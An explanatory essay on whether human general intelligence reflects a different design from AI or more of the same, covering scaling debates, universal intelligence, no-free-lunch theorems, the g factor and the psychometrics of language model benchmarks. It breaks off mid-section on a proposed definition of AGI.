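# Is human general intelligence a different design, or more of the same? The evidence, and why the gap with AI is hard to measure

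## What does it mean to say people have a different design?

Human general intelligence is the ability of one person to learn many different kinds of things. The same brain learns to speak, drive a car and follow an abstract argument, although evolution did not prepare it for cars or proofs. AI systems now do many such tasks well, some of them better than most people, but they tend to need far more data to learn them. In a standard example from Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while the self-driving systems of the time needed millions or billions of labelled examples.

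Researchers disagree about why. Some conclude that the human mind has an organisation or a way of learning that current AI lacks. Others answer that people have more of something both share, or that they already know most of what a new task requires. "Generality" can mean the range of tasks a system can do or the range it can learn to do, and this disagreement is mainly about learning. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) deny that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way, but they accept that people learn a wide range of things quickly.

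### How developers build and train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very long sequence of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. People often compare parameters loosely with synapses, the connections between brain cells. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Most current models are transformers, which repeat one kind of layer many times. Each layer lets every position in a text draw on the positions before it. The model takes in text as tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than a word, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next.

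The parameters start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a program runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts the parameters a little at a time, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity it drives down is the average surprise, or loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

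Here θ is the model's parameters, N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigned to the actual token x_t given the tokens before it.

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2020), explained why learning to guess the next token might teach a machine more than word patterns. It gave rough figures for prediction error, measured in bits per character. Random guessing has an error of 8 bits. Learning how often letters and spaces occur reduces it to about 5, and learning spelling and punctuation reduces it to 3 or 4. Sentences begin to make sense at around 2, and people reach about 0.7. Late in training, a real gain in understanding hardly changes the average error. For example, a model that always refers to Janelle as "she" beats one that picks "he" or "she" at random by less than 0.02 bits. Gwern argued that a model can remove the last fractions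 of a bit only by learning causality and common sense. The argument could still fail in practice, Gwern noted, if there isn't enough text in the world or if abstraction needs an entirely different architecture.

GPT-3 persuaded him that it had not failed. Given a few worked examples in its prompt, the model could do arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams without separate training for each task. Picking up a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to the model's parameters, is called in-context learning.

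Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, which trains on scores instead of on text to imitate. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, described the basic procedure to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*. The model gets a problem and takes thousands of steps, perhaps hundreds of thousands, before it produces a solution. A grader scores the solution, and that score becomes the training signal for every step along the way. In the general form that Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, give, the learner looks for the policy, a rule for choosing actions, that on average earns the largest value of

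$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T$$

where r_0 is the reward for the first action, r_1 for the second and so on up to the last step T, and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a language model an action is the next token, and in the simplest setup every reward is zero until the final score.

Once a developer releases a model, its parameters normally stay fixed. The model can still pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, at least while they remain there, which is called in-context learning. Dupoux and colleagues conclude that deployed models learn essentially nothing, which is right about the parameters but leaves out in-context learning.

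### Four meanings of "design"

A person and a language model could differ in wiring, learning rule, what they are rewarded for, or built-in knowledge. Writers use "design" for all four, so a claim about design may be true in one sense and false in another.

Wiring, or "architecture", means the parts of a learning system, how they connect and what each computes. A transformer is nearly uniform, whereas the brain has regions with different jobs. Dupoux and colleagues think a machine that learned as children do would also need distinct parts: one system that learns by observing, another that learns by acting, and a controller that decides which to use and when.

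The learning rule determines how experience changes the parameters. In language models, it makes small corrections, and engineers run it in planned stages and then switch it off. A child's learning has no such cut-off, and no one schedules it. A toddler with a new toy may learn by handling it at random, copying another child, following a parent's instruction or just imagining what the toy could do. The wiring and the learning rule can vary separately. For example, an engineer could keep the transformer and let its parameters go on changing in use, though this might not work well.

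People and AI models also differ in what counts as success. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction of text, and reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader scores. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, told Patel in *Richard Sutton* that predicting tokens is not a goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world. Hunger, pain and curiosity drive people. Sutskever suspects that emotions serve people as a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going, available long before the final result. He recalled a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man stayed articulate and could solve small puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. One remembered case proves little about the brain, but it illustrates how a fault in the reward system could badly impair someone who could still reason.

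Built-in knowledge, or a prior, is whatever a learner knows or assumes before it sees the data for a task. Some of it may not look like knowledge. Dupoux and colleagues mention the idea that infants' blurred eyesight and tightly coupled muscles act as a curriculum, because they limit how many things a baby has to sort out at once.

The apparent size of the human head start depends on when one starts counting. An untrained network knows nothing about the world, while a newborn has at least the prior that evolution supplied. But a pretrained model starts a new task having already trained on more text than any person could read, so the fair comparison may be with a teenager who has spent years seeing and moving. Patel suggested to Sutskever that pretraining might correspond to either childhood or evolution. Sutskever replied that it is meant to do the work of both but closely resembles neither.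 He said a 15-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction as much data as a pretrained model and knows much less, but knows it more deeply.

### Three explanations, and what would refute them

According to the architectural explanation, human generality comes from wiring or a learning rule that current AI lacks and would not gain from growth alone. The explanation predicts a lasting difference in sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Even if developers enlarge current models and train them on more data, the models should still need many more examples than people do on tasks that are new to both. If larger models of the same kind come to need as few examples as people, the explanation is false.

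The quantitative explanation attributes the difference to how much people and models have of the same things, such as capacity, data and training time. If it is right, sample efficiency will climb towards the human level as models grow, with no change in their organisation. A model that matched a person in capacity and experience but still learned far more slowly would refute it, but nobody knows how to match the two. Sutskever told Patel that human neurons may do more computing than people assume. If so, a model that appears to equal the brain in size is effectively much smaller. Advocates of the quantitative explanation can always use this to explain away a disappointing result, so the test is informative only if both sides agree beforehand on how many parameters are equivalent to a synapse.

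According to the inherited-knowledge explanation, people learn new tasks quickly because evolution, culture and earlier experience have already given them most of what they need. If so, their advantage over machines should shrink as tasks become less like anything these sources prepared them for. If the advantage stays just as large where none of them could have helped, the explanation fails. Sutskever treats mathematics and coding as evidence against the explanation, but their recent origin rules out only help from evolution, not from school or culture.

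Most serious positions combine these explanations. Dupoux and colleagues combine architecture with inheritance. They propose a new architecture and would set its starting state through an outer loop of optimisation modelled on evolution, within which each agent learns over its own lifetime. Gwern holds that a network trained on enough varied tasks acquires informative priors and then needs fewer examples for the next task, so on his account quantity helps by producing knowledge. He also suspects that recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one step at a time, would have succeeded at GPT-3's scale too, and that transformers mainly made this cheaper. If he is right, a better architecture can greatly reduce the cost of computing, but greater scale could still make up for its absence.

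### Who leans which way

Sutskever leans towards the view that AI models are missing a principle. He told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and he doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform them. He says he has ideas about what the principle is but declined to discuss them, so nobody else can test them yet. His emphasis has changed, since Gwern in 2020 named him among the people at OpenAI who believed in scale when the rival laboratories did not.

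In lecture slides, LeCun (2024) wrote that models which generate text token by token cannot approach human-level intelligence, and that the field is "missing something really big". His co-authorship of the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues shows that a person can believe that humans learn in a distinctive way without believing that they are general. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI built on brain-like principles, expects human-level AI to come from a brain-like learning algorithm that today's language models lack. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need added machinery for manipulating symbols.

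The usual text on the other side is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Looking back over seventy years of AI research, Sutton found that systems built on researchers' own understanding of a problem kept losing to general methods that used more computation. Deep search beat the world chess champion in 1997. Go followed about twenty years later, when systems combined search with learning from self-play, and by then statistical methods had won in speech recognition. Sutton recommended building in only the methods by which a system discovers things. This history of what worked in engineering is only indirect evidence about how brains work.

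Sutton doesn't expect language models to reach human-level generality by growing, either. He said in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that following the lesson means looking for "fancy algorithms", so long as they scale with computation. He considers language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they used enormous computation but depend on a finite stock of human writing. He expects systems that learn continually from their own experience to replace them. His position on the learning rule is therefore closer to LeCun's than his essay's reputation suggests. Unlike most people in this dispute, he cares little about what sets humans apart, and he told Patel that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

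Gwern is the clearer advocate of quantity. His strong scaling hypothesis is that once engineers have an architecture that scales, training ever larger networks will produce more sophisticated behaviour, much as human brains look like scaled-up primate brains. He contrasted this with a weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind, in which researchers must still invent the right algorithm for each part of a mammalian brain and can then scale each part up.

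### One algorithm or a collection of skills

People often state the architectural explanation as the belief that humans have one simple algorithm that machines don't. The forum essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* defines general intelligence as compact if a single procedure, not assembled from narrower ones, efficiently solves real-world problems in every field. The alternative is an ensemble, in which general ability comes from selecting, creating and combining many narrow procedures. If intelligence is compact, getting better at prediction in one field should transfer to others, while an ensemble has to learn each field more or less from scratch.

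The essay's author, who calls the piece exploratory, thinks people are ensembles of specialised parts. Damage to one region of the visual cortex can leave an adult unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects, and a very rare condition has the reverse effect. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they specialise in human faces. The brain damage is decent evidence that the adult brain has specialised parts. The change in babies is weaker evidence, because a single general learning algorithm that met mostly human faces would narrow in the same way. Dupoux and colleagues cite the same finding as an example of learning from the statistics of what an infant sees. The essay also reports that in people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading Braille, which is some evidence against the author's view.

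A commenter under the essay suggested a third possibility, a learner that needs special-purpose processes but can generate them as tasks arise. The author replied that this was mostly what he had meant by an ensemble. This changes the question, because the learning procedure can be compact even if everything it produces is a patchwork of specialised processes. Gwern describes large networks similarly, as one simple training process that yields a vast number of sub-models. Sutskever's undisclosed principle could also fill a brain with separate skills. Specialised circuits in an adult brain therefore don't count against either view, because Gwern and Sutskever disagree about whether engineers already have the right learning procedure.

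## Are human beings general at all?

If human intelligence is a large collection of specialized abilities, there is less for a special architecture to explain. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, argued on a podcast in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that people only seem general to themselves. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that his main example was chess. A player has to look ahead through a branching tree of moves and replies, but the human brain searches the tree slowly and has too little memory to hold many branches. LeCun usually favors architectural explanations, but here he attributes a human weakness to a shortage of speed and memory.

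Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it has to learn, but said that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models both come close to this. As for chess, he thought it amazing that people with brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented it at all, along with science and the 747.

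LeCun and Hassabis disagree more about the word "general" than about today's machines. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos a month later, LeCun repeated his view that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, while Hassabis still gave a timeline for human-level AI. Both treat people as having something that AI systems lack.

### The case for calling people specialists

LeCun set out the argument at length in February 2026 with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. They separate two things people mean when they call humans general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many things, such as planning, walking, handling objects and thinking abstractly. The other is that a person can train for any task, whether medicine, plumbing or advanced mathematics. They consider both circular, because anyone who uses human activities as the standard of generality will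 find that humans meet it.

They argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because the best computers are better and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly hard. That seems right about playing strength, but it leaves out how much practice he needed to reach his level. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) had used chess to make nearly the opposite point. If the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him, would be useless until engineers reworked it. A modern program that learns by playing itself could retrain under the new rules, so the comparison would now depend on how many games the human and the program each needed to adapt.

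Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers often do better at things people find hard, such as chess, than at things people find easy, such as walking. They argue that evolution honed the skills people needed to survive, so these feel effortless even when they are difficult. LeCun makes a similar point when he says that computers mastered calculus decades ago but robots still can't do what any cat can. The paradox is decent evidence that people inherit a lot of help with seeing and moving, as the inherited-knowledge explanation would predict. It doesn't explain how people also manage to learn calculus, which does not feel effortless.

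Goldfeder and colleagues say people feel general because we can't perceive our own blind spots. This claim can be tested, because comparing people with other animals and machines reveals some of those blind spots. Bats navigate by echo far better than people do. Legg and Hutter mention that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than by other senses, so rats would score too low on a test built around human senses. Goldfeder and colleagues add statistical inference with very many variables, at which people are weak and computers strong. Human ability has limits, though a few examples can't establish how narrow it is.

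Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of artificial general intelligence. A system would qualify if it could learn to outperform people at anything they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure this by how fast the system acquires new skills, because a checklist of skills would never be complete. They say this is closest to François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, but they reject his use of humans as the benchmark.

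The researchers acknowledge that their proposal leaves "useful" undefined. It also doesn't specify whether learning speed is measured in hours, examples or computation. A program that learns chess by playing a million games overnight takes less time than a person but needs far more games, so which of them counts as the faster learner depends on the unit.

### Universal intelligence as a formula

The universal intelligence that Hassabis had in mind has an exact definition. Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter began with an informal one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned it into a score:

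$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
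- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. One that takes 10 bits to describe counts for 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits counts for about a millionth. Legg and Hutter illustrate an environment with a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. With fair coins the best policy is to always guess one, but if the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess. The agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in, and a slow learner misses early rewards. Goldfeder and colleagues object that the definition emphasises ability over adaptability. Their objection overlooks how much of the score an agent can earn only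 by learning.

On this scale, Deep Blue scores lower than a crude program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. The crude program can exploit simple regularities in a great many environments, while Deep Blue can only play chess. Legg and Hutter were unsure whether people would score very highly compared with some machine learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is set up to process signals from human sense organs.

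Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes a practical test hard to build. The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects that justification. If the formula gave more weight to environments full of solid objects and other people, humans would presumably score higher.

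Hassabis is therefore right that a person could fall far short of universal intelligence and still be general in some weaker sense. Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing the two. They think people lack both universal intelligence and generality in Hassabis's sense, the capacity to adapt to any computable task.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem assumes

They base part of their case against generality on the no-free-lunch theorem, which they summarise as the finding that no single algorithm works best for every problem. The theorem is correct, but it depends on a particular way of averaging performance across problems.

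Suppose a learner has to label three pictures as "cat" or "not cat" and has seen the correct labels for two. Those labels are consistent with either answer for the third, so if both answers are equally likely, any guess is right half the time. The same holds for any number of pictures, so every learner's average score on unseen examples, across all possible labellings, is 50%. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) notes that this result depends on treating every possible distribution of data as equally likely, and that learning is impossible under this assumption.

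A similar theorem covers optimisation, the search for the best of many options. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint show that all search methods perform equally well on average over a finite set of problems if and only if every problem is equally likely and the set is closed under permutation. Closure means that for each problem, the set also contains every version made by shuffling which option has which value. For example, walking uphill is a good way to search a map for its highest point because real land has slopes. For the theorem to apply, every scrambled map would have to be just as likely as the real one, including maps on which the height of one spot is no guide to the height of the next. Igel and Toussaint conclude that problems that matter in practice are unlikely to meet the condition. According to *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum*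 (2014), no such theorem holds for options that vary continuously along the real numbers, except in a few extreme cases.

How much structure real problems share is then an empirical question. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) studied it through compression in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, since data with a pattern has a shorter description. At most about one random string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits. But when they used trained neural networks to compress the labels in real datasets, they could shorten most of them well beyond what chance would allow.

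They then took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged them as images and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks learned from the tables even though the data had no spatial structure, and the researchers could prove limits on the networks' error that accounted for most of their performance. GPT-3 also gave simple number sequences far higher probability than complicated ones. Even untrained language models, with random parameters, gave simpler sequences higher probability.

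Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can handle many unrelated kinds of problem, though their experiments don't show that it would handle each as well as a specialist could. The experiments show that a learner's necessary assumptions can be very broad, so a person would not need a separate inherited prior for each subject. Legg and Hutter gave a similar answer to critics who cited the theorem, pointing out that their formula gives environments unequal weights.

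Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, without relying on the theorem, that specialists tend to do better than generalists when tasks compete for resources. A system that divides a fixed supply of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. Training one model on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, which engineers call negative transfer, and DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted protein structures so well partly because its designers built it for that one problem. But Goldfeder and colleagues grant that tasks with common structure can help one another, and their argument doesn't establish whether the tasks people learn more typically compete or help one another.

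### Computing anything and learning anything

Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines can't explain why a teenager learns to drive from less experience than an AI system. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows fixed rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape, and it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. A person with unlimited paper and time could do the same by following a program line by line, but so could a laptop with unlimited storage. Hassabis himself attributes this ability to both brains and AI models.

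Carrying out a procedure is also different from discovering one. Someone with a chess engine's code and enough centuries could work out its next move by hand and be no better at chess afterwards. Hassabis did speak of learning, and he added "enough time and memory (and data)", but people may not have enough of any of these in a lifetime. Goldfeder and colleagues write that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

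Simple arithmetic supports them. A rule that takes ten yes-or-no facts and returns a yes or a no has to cover 1,024 combinations of facts, so there are 2 to the power 1,024 possible rules, a number with 309 digits. Nearly all of these rules have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise all 1,024 cases. With a hundred facts there would be about 10 to the power 30 cases, more than any person or computer could store.

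The same arithmetic applies to every physical learner, so it can't show that people are narrower than cats or language models. All of them cover a tiny share of the possible rules. It also gives each patternless rule the same weight as each of the few that anyone would want to learn, much as the no-free-lunch theorem does. A more useful definition of "general" compares learners by how many different tasks they can learn in a world like ours, and how much experience they need to do so.

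### Learning what evolution never posed

Both sides credit people with a lot by that measure. Hassabis's 747 is partly evidence about culture, because many people built up the knowledge behind it over generations, but each engineer still had to learn the mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address, and they give chess as an example of a task outside that range. But Carlsen and many less gifted players have learned chess. Their stated objection is that people can't reach a high level at such tasks, but people could still learn them quickly.

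So LeCun and Hassabis can both accept that people use the experience of a single lifetime to adapt to many tasks they didn't evolve to do. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads DeepMind's Gemini models, thinks today's models still can't learn from experience.

The competing explanations all have to account for this human adaptability. A list of evolved skills isn't enough, because no ancestor played chess, but no explanation has to describe a brain that could learn everything. The architectural explanation needs a way of learning that works far beyond the problems it evolved for. The quantitative explanation requires that capacity that evolved for other purposes can also be used for chess. The inherited-knowledge explanation has to include what a beginner already brings to the board, such as recognising objects, taking turns and understanding a teacher. Carlsen's defeats by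 computers don't help to choose among these explanations. It would help more to know how many games he and a machine each needed to reach the same strength, and what knowledge each started with.

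## How is general ability measured, in people and in machines?

Psychologists have measured general ability for more than a century, but their best-known measure ranks people against one another. It is therefore poorly suited to measuring the abilities that nearly all people share, and a comparison with AI needs to capture those abilities.

### From test scores to the g factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. The pattern has held across cultures and many sets of tests, as Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Spearman proposed that a single quantity, which he called g for general intelligence, explained it.

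A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. Suppose a group of people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and visual puzzles, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.6. A psychologist rescales each test so that its scores have a variance, or spread, of 1, which makes the total variance 3. The next step is to find the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from person to person, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Here the tests are interchangeable, so each gets the same weight, 1/√3, and the variance of the sum is

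$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1+1+1+6\times 0.6\right)=2.2$$

where the 6 appears because each of the three pairs of tests counts twice. This weighted sum, the first principal component, accounts for 2.2 of the 3 units of variance, or 73%. If the tests had been unrelated, it would have accounted for only 33%. For real tests on people, Krakauer gives a typical range of 40–60%.

Factor analysis, a related method, separates what the tests share from what is peculiar to each. In the same example, it treats every score as 0.77 times g plus something specific to that test, so any two tests correlate at 0.77 × 0.77, or about 0.6. By this method g accounts for 60% of the variance, which is less than the first component's share because that component also picks up some of what is peculiar to each test. The first component's share also depends on the number of tests. For ten tests that all correlated at 0.6,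 it would be 64% of the variance. Percentages from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

The g factor is a robust finding. Krakauer cites work in which g factors from separately designed sets of tests correlated with one another above 0.95. The g factor also predicts job performance, education and health.

### What g leaves out

But g only describes differences between people. If everyone's scores rose by the same amount, the correlations would stay the same, and so would each person's standing on g. *How Can the Current State of AI Guide Future Conversations* (Kanaya and Magine, 2024) describes a similar rise, the Flynn effect, in which IQ scores increased worldwide over about 70 years, with the largest gains on tests of abstract puzzles. An IQ score compares a person with a reference group, so when test publishers update the group, the average returns to 100 and the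 new scores no longer show the rise.

Abilities that hardly vary between people also have little effect on how they rank. Almost every child learns to speak from ordinary conversation, for example, yet this ability is one of the clearest differences between people and language models. Researchers have also reported a g factor in mice, meaning that some mice do better than others on many tasks, but this doesn't explain why people can learn algebra and mice can't.

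### One pattern, several possible causes

A common factor doesn't have to come from a common mechanism. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity in the mind that would cause it. Spearman believed in psychological g and described it as mental energy. Later researchers have suggested that it is processing speed or a particular network of brain regions. If people differ in something like this and every test depends on it, their scores on the tests will correlate.

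Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different cause in 2006, which they called mutualism. Abilities start out independent but help one another grow. A child with a good vocabulary learns more from books, for example, and what she learns helps her reason. In the model, the abilities eventually settle at

$$x_i = K_i + m\sum_{j \neq i} x_j$$

where x_i is the final level of ability i, K_i is the level it would have reached alone, and m is how much it gains from each point of every other ability. Suppose there are three abilities whose K values are completely unrelated. If m is 0.24, the final abilities correlate at about 0.6. The first component again accounts for about 73% of the variance, though there was no general ability at the start.

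In their 2016 process overlap theory, Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway argue that each test draws on many mental processes and that some, such as controlling attention, are used in a great many tests. An older, simpler idea from the psychologist Godfrey Thomson shows how this overlap can make test scores correlate. If each test depends on ten independent, equally important processes, and two tests share six of them, their scores correlate at 6/10, or 0.6. Kovacs and Conway add that a weak shared process can be a bottleneck that strength in other processes can't make up for.

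All three accounts can therefore produce the same table of correlations, so analyzing that table cannot show which is right, but experiments might. If mutualism is right, teaching children more vocabulary should later improve their reasoning, whereas if Spearman's fixed mental energy caused the correlations, a boost to one test would not spread to others. Even if Spearman were right, his account would explain only why some people score higher than others, because a mechanism that everyone has to the same degree would not show up in g.

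### Common factors in language models

Researchers have run the same analysis on AI, with language models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) explains that this analysis became feasible only when there were enough capable models to compare. It analysed 29 models and found separate but related factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension accounted for the most shared variance, 33%, and correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count.

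In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a stronger general factor in a much larger sample of 591 models. Scores on the 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Models with more parameters scored higher on this factor, with diminishing returns. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call the result achievement rather than intelligence, because it looked more like acquired knowledge than an ability to solve new problems. *Defining Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion, partly because of how developers train and test their systems.

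Work from 2026 found general factors at least as strong. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer found that the first component explained 90% of the variance in 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science.

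These figures are higher than the usual 40–60% for people, but that doesn't make models more general than people. The models in a sample often differ enormously in training compute, the amount of computation that went into training them, and this can produce a strong factor by itself. Suppose a model's score on every benchmark is simply its compute, on some suitable scale, plus random noise that is independent for each benchmark. The correlation between any two benchmarks is then

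$$r = \frac{V_c}{V_c + V_n}$$

where V_c is the variance due to compute and V_n is the variance due to noise. If compute varies nine times as much as the noise, the benchmarks correlate at 0.9, and the first component of five benchmarks accounts for 92% of the variance. If a researcher now picks models with more similar compute, so that the ratio falls to 1, the correlation drops to 0.5 and the component to 60%. No model has changed, and by construction the benchmarks never had anything in common except compute.

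Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that if existing benchmarks don't measure intelligence, a new one that correlates with them probably doesn't either. They cite a 2024 finding by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues that model families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn training compute into capability. They also note that many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard derive from a few pretrained ones, so a sample of hundreds of models may contain far fewer independent cases than a sample of hundreds of people.

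Newer models tend to be better at everything, and release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation on each of Krakauer's benchmarks. After he subtracted this trend, the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance, so steady progress over time doesn't fully explain the factor. The factor could still largely reflect differences in compute, because companies release small and large models in the same month.

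Krakauer also found that the factor weakened, from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those released in the following six months. He thinks laboratories had begun to specialise. That may be right, but each group had only seven models, and the percentage would also fall if the later models differed less in compute. He calls the results provisional.

The more serious limitation for the question of human design is that nearly all these models are transformers trained on overlapping collections of text. Their architecture hardly varies, so it can't explain much of the variation in their scores, however important it is. The same is true of people, whose brains are all organised in much the same way. Factor analysis of either group alone could therefore miss a decisive difference in architecture between the two.

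### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, gives each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It places models and benchmarks on the same scale and fits the scale to a large table of results. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and a_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a_b is 1, a model one unit more capable should score 73%, and one two units more capable 88%.

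Benchmarks stop distinguishing between new models once they all score close to 100%, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have few tests in common. The index can still compare them if models from the years between were tested on both the old benchmarks and the new ones. However, two models with opposite strengths can get the same score.

The index ranks models against other models. Epoch could in principle add people by giving them the same benchmarks, but the two sets of scores would be comparable only if the benchmarks measured the same ability in people as in models.

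### Measurement invariance

Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance and developed it to check whether a test is fair to different groups of people. Sühr and colleagues illustrate the problem with a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but nobody would take a reading of 0 to mean that the robot had died.

In a simple model of a test, the score on item i is

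$$X_i = b_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

- ξ is the trait that the test is meant to measure, such as reasoning ability.
- λ_i is the loading, or how much the score rises with each unit of the trait.
- b_i is the baseline, the score expected when the trait is at zero.
- ε_i is random error.

Suppose that on some reasoning test people have a baseline of 20 and gain 10 points per unit of ability. Someone with an ability of 4 scores 60. A language model that saw many of the questions in training might have a baseline of 50, and then it needs an ability of only 1 to score 60 as well. Their scores are equal even though one reasons far better than the other. Full invariance rules this out by requiring

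$$P(X \mid \xi,\ \text{group}) = P(X \mid \xi)$$

Test-takers with the same level of the trait must have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. A weaker version of this condition requires only that the loadings be equal in both groups.

The direct evidence that language models violate invariance comes mainly from personality questionnaires. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the loadings estimated from models' answers differ substantially from those for people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, by up to 1.5 points on the answer scale. The models' answers could look consistent on a standard measure of reliability even when the five personality traits the questionnaire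 was built to measure did not appear in them.

Ability tests have right answers, so the failure of personality questionnaires doesn't prove that ability tests fail too. But there are reasons to doubt ability tests, even for comparing models with each other. MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so extra training in law can raise a model's average score more than extra training in chemistry. Sühr and colleagues think it absurd to say that the law training therefore makes the model more intelligent.

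Testing invariance properly would require a representative sample of models, and researchers haven't agreed on what that would be. They also haven't agreed on whether a model counts as an individual or a population. But experimenters can do things with models that they can't do with people, such as controlling what a model has learned before a test or giving it the same question with the answers in a different order.

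### Ten human abilities as a test for AI

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed attempt to score AI on human abilities. They define artificial general intelligence as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human abilities that psychologists built from over a century of factor analysis. It has g at the top, broad abilities such as memory and reasoning below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom.

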